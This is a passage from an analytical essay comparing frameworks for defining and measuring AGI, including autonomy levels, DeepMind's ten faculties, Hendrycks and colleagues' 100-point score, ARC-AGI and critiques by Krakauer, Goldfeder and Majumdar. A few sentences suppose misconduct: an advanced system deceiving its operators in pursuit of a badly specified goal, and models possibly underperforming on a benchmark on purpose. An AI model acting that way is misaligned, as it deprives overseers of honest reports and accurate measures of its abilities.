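Evidence from use also suggests that autonomy depends on more than capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, including the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code's longest stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was fairly steady, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests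 that users also learned to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. Session length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, however, since a slow agent also takes longer.

### How the levels relate to risk

Morris and colleagues expect different risks at different levels. Below Expert AGI, most of the danger comes from people using AI carelessly or maliciously. Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but could put many people out of work as machines replaced them in more industries. Many fears about human extinction concern Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, because a system that outperforms its operators at most things might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If AI moved up the levels faster than diplomacy could adapt, the first country to build a superintelligence might also gain a large military advantage.

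These are predictions, and a system's overall level is only a rough guide to its dangers. Morris and colleagues warn about a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. The system in the twenty-task example could fit this description and still be rated Emerging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses Exceptional AGI as its reference point for severe risks, but only as an illustration. It says no single level can mark where these risks begin, because different harms depend on different capabilities.

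Risk also depends on what a system can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. The two systems might be equally good at finance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the ability to affect things as a separate property, called efficacy, and rate it by how much an agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world. AlphaGo, for example, chooses its own moves but can affect only a game of Go.

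Morris and colleagues say that their description of the highest autonomy level, Level 5, assumes a fully autonomous AI can act as people intend without constant oversight and will consult them when appropriate. But they also list misalignment as a risk of this level. An unsupervised system that pursues the wrong goal fits neither their description of Level 5 nor any lower level, although a scale meant for assessing risk needs to include this case most. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem by defining full autonomy only as the ability to do all tasks without oversight or control. They argue that nobody should aim for it unless the system is reliably aligned, its capabilities are significantly limited and its effects are fully contained.

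## From principles to tests: tasks, human baselines and scores

To give a system a level, an examiner needs a list of tasks, people's scores on the same tasks and a way of combining the results. Morris and colleagues supplied none of these. They thought the job was too complex for one paper and wanted a wider range of people involved, so they only described what a benchmark should be like. Later, Google DeepMind published a plan for measuring ten mental faculties, and researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave two existing models scores out of 100.

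### What a benchmark should contain

Morris and colleagues wanted a broad set of tasks covering language, mathematics, logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills. They also wanted some tasks to be open-ended or interactive, even if people had to judge the results, because they suspected such tasks resemble real life better than the usual AI tests.

They also wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Developers can't train a system for a task that doesn't exist yet, so success on new tasks is good evidence of generality. But adding tasks makes it harder to compare systems over time. A system that scores 70% in 2028 may be better than one that scored 80% in 2026 if the added tasks are hard. Testers could rerun the older system on the new tasks if its developer still offers it.

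"Levels of AGI" emphasizes tests of three metacognitive abilities. The first is learning new skills, including choosing a suitable way to learn. The second is knowing when to ask for help, which requires a system to predict how well it will do a task and to judge afterwards how well it did. The third is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe, because a system that misunderstands its users can't reliably do what they intend.

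*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by an entrant in a DeepMind contest, describes a way to use bets to test whether a model knows its limits. The examiner lets the model answer or abstain, with points at stake, because the confidence a model reports may have no effect on what it does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. A model that keeps answering questions of a kind it gets right 60% of the time loses an average of one point per question. If it is trying to maximise its points and is indifferent to risk, it is overconfident in practice, whatever confidence it reports.

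Morris and colleagues left open whether people and machines should have tools during the test, and thought the answer might depend on the task. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver the car would replace.

They were wary of borrowing tests from psychology, because a test may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person. For example, someone who can repeat a list of forty digits has an exceptional memory, but any program that stores text can do it. They accepted that a benchmark might include such tests once researchers had checked that the tests suit machines. Both later frameworks rely heavily on psychology, including DeepMind's, which Morris and Legg co-wrote.

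### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues used research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have. Eight are basic, and the last two combine several others.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
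| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking |
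| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They call the list a starting point. Some human abilities may turn out not to matter for machines, and machines already have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

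The list mostly follows the principle of judging capabilities instead of processes, but two entries under "generation" fit the six principles badly. One is control of a body or robot, which Morris and colleagues had excluded as physical, so an examiner has to decide whether a system without a body loses marks. The other is generating internal thoughts, which Burnell and colleagues admit may be impossible to evaluate.

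The evaluation has three stages. In the first, examiners test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that the answers can't be in the system's training data, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. They should range from easy to very hard for people, because machines sometimes fail at things people find easy. They should also vary in format, since a system may be good at multiple-choice questions without being equally good at the subject.

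In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. In the third, examiners calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in at least one faculty will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties can match "at least 50% of the human sample". A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

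The description of the middle profile is true of each faculty separately, but it may not be true of all ten together, because the people a system beats at reasoning may not be the people it beats at memory. If half the sample is better than the system at reasoning and the other half is better at memory, everyone beats it at something. Few people would themselves score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities are correlated, which raises the figure, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only about one in eleven (assuming normally distributed scores). The description of the top profile is more accurate. Only 1% of people beat the system at each faculty, so at most 10% beat it at one or more of the ten.

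Any profile is also uncertain. The tasks may be badly written, or may measure something other than the faculty they are meant to isolate. Generative AI is also partly random, so a system can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. DeepMind later built a test for this inconsistency. It has 544 prompts and checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find more tasks that the best models still get wrong, which is one way to keep a benchmark open to new tasks.

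A profile measures what a system can do, but it leaves out other things that affect how useful or safe the system is. Burnell and colleagues mention its speed, since a system that takes six hours to book a flight is less useful than one that takes a minute. They also mention its propensities (what it tends to do), such as how willing it is to take risks.

### What the contest produced

Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In March 2026 DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, invited the public to write tests for these four faculties and for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, including four grand prizes of $25,000.

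One grand prize went to GAUGE, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' company, Eros Innovation. GAUGE tests whether a model that recognises its own uncertainty also acts on it by declining to answer. The researchers tried it on eight models, with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of two sets of simple games. In the first, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon the farm. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of game time on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building because it "must finish what I started". In the second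 set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn but kept retesting worse ones until about the thirteenth, when the rules reversed.

These failures are informative because the games are easy for people. But the evidence for that comes from five testers, far short of the large representative sample that Burnell and colleagues want.

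Another entrant tested planning with staff rosters. A computer can calculate the best possible roster, so the examiner can give partial credit for one that comes close. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports these scores out of 100 for the four leading models, on problems ranging from 105 to 3,360 shifts to fill:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
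| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

GPT-5.4 is second on average but last of the four on large problems, where Claude Opus 4.6 is second. A test with only small problems would have found little difference between the top three. This is a good reason to vary the difficulty, and it shows that a single score for "planning" depends on the mixture of problems.

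Each entry covered one faculty, so the contest could not produce a full profile of any system. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues drew are of hypothetical systems.

### Testing a system with its tools

The rosters also show why it matters whether a system may use tools. The entrant found the best rosters with OR-Tools, a free software package. A system that could run OR-Tools might get full marks by describing the problem to it correctly. That would be useful to an employer but would reveal little about how well the model plans.

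Burnell and colleagues want examiners to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools and instructions. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, so an outsider may be unable to separate the model from the rest. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the performance customers get.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the intelligence examiners attribute to a model will depend on its harness, the software around it, as though people became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A tool can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but only search skill if it can use the internet. They think examiners will have to decide for each test which tools to allow, and that people in the baseline should at least have the same ones.

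Giving humans and AI systems the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the tools can still change what the test measures. If both can search the internet, a test designed to measure memory measures searching instead. This may not matter much for a definition of AGI, since a system that can always look up a date has little need to remember it, but it matters more when someone wants to know why a system failed.

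Results also depend on the wording of the instructions. When models did poorly on early versions of Turn Bench, its designer worried that they might be playing badly on purpose, perhaps to entertain the user. A score reflects both what a model can do and how much of it the prompt brings out, so the designer would prefer to test each model with many different prompts.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

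The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of ability tests. Their main method was factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as spotting what is missing from a picture at the bottom. Most major ability tests that clinicians give to individuals now reflect this theory.

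Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
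| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning and theory of mind | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
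| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored more than twice as much as GPT-4, but the whole gain of 30 points came from seven domains. The other three, speed and the two kinds of long-term memory, didn't improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029, but that forecast assumes that progress in mathematics and speech will lead to progress in memory.

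The framework's web page still listed only these two scores in August 2026. The 57% figure describes a model from 2025 and does not measure how far later models are from AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task and give examples instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can write new questions and judge the answers by hand, so developers can't simply train a model on the test. But two examiners may choose different questions, or mark the same answer differently, and arrive at different scores, so the results are harder to check than those of a fixed test.

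Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover human cognition incompletely and lack robust comparisons with people. The complaint about coverage partly depends on how one divides up the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues treat theory of mind as a small part of reasoning, while DeepMind lists social cognition as one of its ten faculties. The Hendrycks framework has no separate domain for metacognition, although Morris and colleagues considered it essential. It does have a full domain for speed, which DeepMind's list omits.

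The lack of a human comparison is more serious. The sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of well-educated adults could answer one of these, but probably few could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't mean to require the combined knowledge of all educated people, but a perfect score on such questions may come close to requiring it. Until people take the tests, nobody can say whether a typical well-educated adult would score 95 or 70. If it's 70, a system could match the adult in the definition and still be 30 points short of AGI.

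### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage. It would forget every customer, correction and instruction as soon as a conversation ended, so it couldn't do most jobs. Yet its ordinary average would be 90%, which makes it look nearly like an AGI.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so this system would score 0%. Another option is to report only the lowest score. The table shows what happens as the weak domain improves and the other nine stay at 100%.

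| Score in the weak domain | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93.3% | 50% |

The geometric mean penalizes weaknesses, but it is very sensitive to small changes near zero. Going from 0% to 1% in one domain, which might mean answering one more question, raises the total by 63 points. A zero in any domain also hides progress in the others. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% because neither got any points for memory storage, even though GPT-5 was much better at almost everything else.

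The best average depends on how far a strength can make up for a weakness. A system that forgets conversations might keep notes in a file and reread them. If this works well, the ordinary average is too generous, but an overall score of zero is too harsh. Under DeepMind's approach, a built-in notes file would count as part of the system, so the system's memory score would rise.

The weights similarly affect the score. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten domains equally to give priority to breadth, but this weighting isn't neutral because it depends on how the domains were chosen. Three of them cover memory, which therefore makes up 30% of the score, whereas DeepMind's list counts memory as one faculty out of ten. GPT-5 would score about 44% if storage alone counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, and about 63% if storage didn't count.

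The choice of weights and averaging method affects only what a partial score, such as 57%, means. It doesn't affect when a system qualifies as an AGI, because a system with full marks in all ten domains scores 100% under any weighting or average. A score of 57% does not show that a system can do 57% of what people do, or that developers have done 57% of the work.

### Whether general intelligence is a correlation

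In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute objects that AI researchers have mostly ignored what psychologists mean by general intelligence. Psychologists use the term for the correlations between abilities, which Charles Spearman observed in 1904, not for the number of abilities someone has.

To measure this, a researcher can calculate the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. In human test results, it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation. If it accounted for 100%, one number per person would predict every score.

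Krakauer applied the method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. He collected results for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, partly because newer models are better at everything. When he removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, which is still higher than in people.

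The "fall" in the title comes from dividing the models into periods and using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the last drop to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Their lead over other models grew more in difficult mathematics than in general knowledge. He concludes that AI is becoming more specialised and that its abilities are diverging rather than converging on a single factor.

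The data are too limited to establish this. The last period has only four models, so one unusual model could change the result greatly, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. When he instead added models one by one to a growing pool, the share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout.

Krakauer also found that most correlations between the five benchmarks turned negative after he removed the first component, and he took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the method itself produces much of this effect. The first component here is almost a plain average of the five scores. Removing it leaves the differences between each model's scores and that model's average, which must sum to roughly zero. Five quantities that sum to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer reports. The better evidence of specialisation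 is that two pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated: difficult mathematics with science, and school mathematics with programming.

Even with better data, a correlation between test scores could not show whether a particular system is an AGI, because it describes a group of systems. Ten models that ranged from terrible to mediocre at everything could have perfectly correlated scores, though none was any good. If every model got full marks on every test, the scores would not vary and there would be no correlation to measure, although each model would be as general as the tests could show.

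Krakauer's argument is more useful as a criticism of applying human tests to machines. The ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use come from the way abilities vary together in people. Because human abilities usually go together, a psychologist can test a few and infer the rest. There is much less reason to trust that inference for a machine. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories, a combination that is rare in people except after certain brain injuries.

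### Which people to compare a system with

The three frameworks use different human baselines. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of people with at least an upper secondary education, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult but don't measure a sample.

Suppose that 20% of adults can read music, and that all of them do better on a sight-reading test than everyone who can't. A system at the 30th percentile of adults who can read music outperforms 30% of that 20%, or 6% of all adults. It also outperforms the 80% who can't read music, so it is at the 86th percentile of all adults. Morris and colleagues still would not rate it Competent at this task, because that rating requires it to reach at least the median of adults who have the skill.

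The rarer the skill, the larger the gap:

| Share of adults with the skill | Percentile among all adults of a system at the 30th percentile of the skilled |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 50% | 65 |
| 20% | 86 |
| 1% | 99.3 |

If only 1% of people have a skill, such as surgery or patent law, a system can pass the 99th percentile of the population and still be worse than most practitioners. Such a score is not evidence that the system is ready to replace surgeons or patent lawyers.

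Leaving out people with less schooling also changes the result. If 25 of every 100 adults lack an upper secondary education and none of those 25 can read music, 75 people remain in the baseline. The system outperforms 61 of them, which puts it at the 81st percentile instead of the 86th. Burnell and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that real situations require knowledge that people usually develop through formal education.

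The gap between the baselines is smaller for faculties than for jobs, since nearly every adult has some attention, memory and ability to plan. But DeepMind counts legal, medical and coding knowledge as part of memory, and writing code as part of generation, so the gap widens again for those two faculties.

The right baseline depends on the question. A hospital considering replacing its interpreters should compare a system with interpreters, but a tourist only needs it to be better than the passer-by they would otherwise ask for help. If AGI means a machine with the general abilities of an ordinary person, a representative sample of people is a suitable baseline, whereas skilled adults suit a definition based on being able to do people's work. A percentile is therefore ambiguous unless its baseline is stated.

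### Isolated abilities and real work

Testing one faculty at a time can explain why a system failed. If a system books the wrong flight, the booking alone doesn't show whether it misread the web page, forgot the date or planned the journey badly, but separate tests of perception, memory and planning might. However, the more an examiner simplifies a task to isolate one faculty, the less it resembles anything people need done. This conflicts with ecological validity, one of the six principles.

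Turn Bench illustrates this trade-off. To save computing costs, the farm game awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, without making it finish the game. The designer found that models that switched correctly almost always went on to win. This is reasonable for measuring flexibility, but an employer needs the work finished. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* says that a good test should either closely match how people will use the model or give stable results when the prompts and context change, and acknowledges that Turn Bench does neither.

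Burnell and colleagues answer that cognitive tests don't replace tests of real work. They recommend cognitive tests for explaining failures and improving models, and tests of real work for deciding whether to deploy a system and predicting its economic effects. The advice is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the case for defining AGI by faculties. A planning score matters because a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects. Burnell and colleagues find this link plausible for theoretical reasons but say that researchers have yet to demonstrate it.

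Krakauer cites research showing that general intelligence predicts job performance and educational attainment in people. Researchers could look for similar evidence about machines by giving many systems both the cognitive tests and real projects, such as the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index, and checking whether the planning scores predict which systems complete the long projects. They would have to compare systems released at about the same time, because newer models tend to be better at everything, and in a mixed group almost any test would seem to predict success at almost any job.

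## Other criteria for judging AGI definitions, and the verdicts they give

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities match those of a well-educated adult. Aguilera Briones gives this definition some of the best marks in a comparison of five, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects it as inconsistent. Aguilera Briones and Goldfeder's group disagree about what a definition should do, and other researchers have different requirements.

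### Skill that a developer can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguished skill at particular tasks from the ability to do tasks a machine has never seen and nobody has prepared it for. People often mix up these two ideas of intelligence. He thought AI researchers mostly measured skill, although many of them wanted machines that could adapt.

In people, skill is good evidence of general ability, because a strong chess player, for example, must have learned the game. But a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers. Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

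A developer can give a program skill through training data or through priors, meaning knowledge built into the system. Suppose three programs each sort 95% of a company's invoices correctly. The first learned from a million examples and the second from twenty. The third needed no examples, because an accountant spent a year writing its rules. If the company then starts handling customs forms, the second program may need only twenty forms, while the first will need another huge set of examples and the third another year of the accountant's time.

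Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. By this definition, the second program is the most intelligent of the three. If the definition ignored priors, the third would rank highest, since it used no examples at all. If it ignored the difficulty of generalising, a program could look efficient by learning from twenty invoices almost identical to those in the test.

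To apply this definition, an examiner has to know how developers made a system, but Morris and colleagues want to judge a system only by what it can do.

Chollet also ranked systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that passed the Coffee Test would generalise broadly, since it could handle kitchens its makers hadn't anticipated, but only within one area of life. The highest rank is for systems that can handle entirely new kinds of task in many areas, and in 2019 only humans and possibly some other species qualified. He called the human version "generality", though he acknowledged that it is general only in a limited sense.

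He rejected the Turing Test because it leaves the verdict to judges who have no clear definition of their own. He also thought that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a test of generality if developers knew the tasks in advance. In the 1960s, for example, the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests using a method that its programmer had worked out and written into it.

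He proposed instead using tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. The test should give reproducible results, and its designers should be able to explain which abilities a good score would demonstrate. It should leave out abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, which Hendrycks and colleagues include.

### What the ARC-AGI puzzles measure

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI), to follow these guidelines. Dynamically Typed's *Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* explains that in each puzzle the solver sees several pairs of grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to continue a line that bounces off the edges.

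The puzzles rely on basic knowledge, such as how to count objects, that Chollet meant to be close to what people are born with. They don't require anything a person has to be taught, not even what an arrow means. The original set had 400 training tasks and 600 test tasks, 200 of which were secret.

This design limits how much a developer can raise a model's score by adding training data. Training on most of the internet gives a model an enormous number of facts, but the puzzles need very few. Developers also can't train a model on the secret puzzles, so it has to work out their rules from a handful of examples. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* sums up the tests' purpose with the question "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

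A harder version, *ARC-AGI-2*, followed in 2025. Chollet and colleagues (2025) tested many people on the puzzles to check that humans could solve them. According to Aguilera Briones, the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private set. This figure does not measure the systems of 2026.

The weakest step is from the definition to the test. The definition takes account of how much a system has practised, but in the first two versions of the test, the score is just the share of puzzles solved. A model that had practised on ten million home-made puzzles of the same kind would therefore get the same credit for the same solutions as one that had practised on ten. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops developers from training a model on the answers, but not from training it on similar grid puzzles. Developers can also raise the score by using more computing power. Aguilera Briones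 reports that the second version was a response to systems that had beaten the first in this way.

The puzzles are also all of one kind. A system might learn rules about grids quickly but be slow to learn how to calm an angry customer. Aguilera Briones raises a similar worry and notes that defenders of ARC-AGI cite the puzzles' deliberate variety.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a broader objection when one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. This seems right, because a system that could already do every existing job but needed years of data to learn a new one would score badly on efficiency and could still put most people out of work. The definition is more useful for predicting how a system will cope with change than for describing what it can do now.

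### Feasible, consistent and assessable

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, say a definition of AGI must meet three criteria to guide research. It must be feasible, meaning that a system that fits it could be built in principle. It must be consistent, so if it claims to describe general intelligence, it must be general in a meaningful way. It must also be assessable, with a clear measure of progress.

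They apply these criteria after arguing that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and people cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but cheap programs play far better than he does. On this view, he isn't objectively good at chess and only seems so because humans in general are bad at it.

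These are their verdicts:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent | Limited to humans and to cognitive tasks |
| Chollet: acquire skills efficiently | Not consistent | Human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" |
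| OpenAI's charter, credited to Morris and colleagues | Not consistent | Limited to work with economic value |
| OpenAI's charter, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | Would need an ever-growing set of tests |
| A definition attributed to Morris and colleagues: do a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | Finite resources can't achieve this |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Covers every computable environment |

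Goldfeder and colleagues list OpenAI's sentence about "economically valuable work" twice in their table, and they wrongly attribute the first entry to Morris and colleagues, who only reviewed the sentence as one of their nine cases. A reader who relied on the table would think that Morris and colleagues define AGI by its economic value. The verdicts on the two entries don't contradict each other, because Goldfeder and colleagues explain that some definitions fail in several ways and that they list only one.

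The definition attributed to Morris and colleagues in their other entry requires performance "matching or exceeding human levels", but according to the explanation beside it, generality requires exceeding them. The charge of infeasibility is also weak. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, but a wide range of human tasks is only a tiny part of the problems those theorems cover. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves insist on this when they argue that people are specialised.

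Their criteria also rule out every possible definition of AGI. They call a definition infeasible if it covers every possible task, and inconsistent if it covers fewer, because then it isn't truly general. Failing this test therefore reveals little about any particular definition.

The problem comes from taking "general" to mean "universal". A general practitioner, for example, is called general without treating every disease. Hassabis similarly accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but a system can count as general without being able to solve every possible problem.

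The argument about Carlsen rests on a confusion between performance and generality. A machine can be better than the best human at one task, but that doesn't show that the range of tasks people can learn is narrow. Carlsen can also learn to drive, cook or speak another language, and the chess program can't.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns. They consider their definition close to Chollet's, but object to the label "general" and to measuring progress against humans.

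It is doubtful whether SAI meets their own third criterion. They haven't defined which tasks are useful, and how fast a system learns also depends on which tasks are chosen. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and Portuguese in a month, while another needs a week for each, an examiner can't say which learns faster overall without deciding how much each task counts. They find the same difficulty in definitions based on performance.

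The argument for building specialists is stronger. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes so well because its designers concentrated on that task, and a system that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at it. But this is advice about what to build, and someone who accepts it still needs a definition of AGI to say what engineers should avoid building.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

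In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that it makes no sense to call a system an AGI without specifying the possible tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. An office's task distribution, for example, might be 60% letters, 30% bookkeeping and 10% scheduling.

Once these are fixed, an AGI must satisfy nine axioms:

- Breadth: it succeeds at a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution.
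- Adaptivity: it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- Transfer: experience with some tasks improves its average performance on others.
- Compositionality: if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without an explosion in cost.
- Robustness: small changes to a task, such as rewording it, rarely make its performance much worse.
- Autonomy: it can pursue high-level goals without special reprogramming.
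- Tool use: access to tools improves its results.
- Calibration: its confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Constraint adherence: it rarely breaks the rules it has to follow, including safety rules.

Some of these are properties that a designer might want but a definition doesn't need. For instance, one requirement is that tools raise the system's average score by a fixed amount. Because scores have a maximum, a system that did everything perfectly without tools couldn't improve, so it would not count as an AGI.

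The first main result is that the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. Suppose a system succeeds at every office task and fails at every farm task, and the breadth axiom allows it to fail up to 10% of tasks. It satisfies the axiom if 5% of the tasks come from farms, but not if 15% do.

Majumdar's proof is less persuasive than this example. It compares two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. Nobody would accept either distribution as a test of general intelligence, but the conclusion also holds for more sensible ones. It applies to "Levels of AGI", which doesn't specify the tasks, and to Legg and Hutter's formula, whose rankings depend on the reference machine.

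A relative property can still be useful. A mountain's height depends on where one measures it from, so geographers agreed to measure from sea level. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" when they don't name the tasks, and a forecaster can answer this objection by naming them.

A second result is supposed to show that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the breadth axiom allows. In the example, a system that fails 5% of the time would still satisfy the axiom after any change that affected less than 5% of the tasks. Only a system at the limit of what the axiom allows is as fragile as the paper claims.

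### Whether a program could certify an AGI

Majumdar claims that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI, even when the tasks, scoring and resources are fixed. If this is right, an AI could not have an infallible procedure for checking whether it, or a successor it had designed, was an AGI.

The proof uses Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can decide. Suppose someone modifies an AGI to run another program first and start work only when that program finishes. The modified system is an AGI only if the other program eventually finishes. A program that could always tell whether a system is an AGI could therefore always tell whether another program would finish, and no program can do that.

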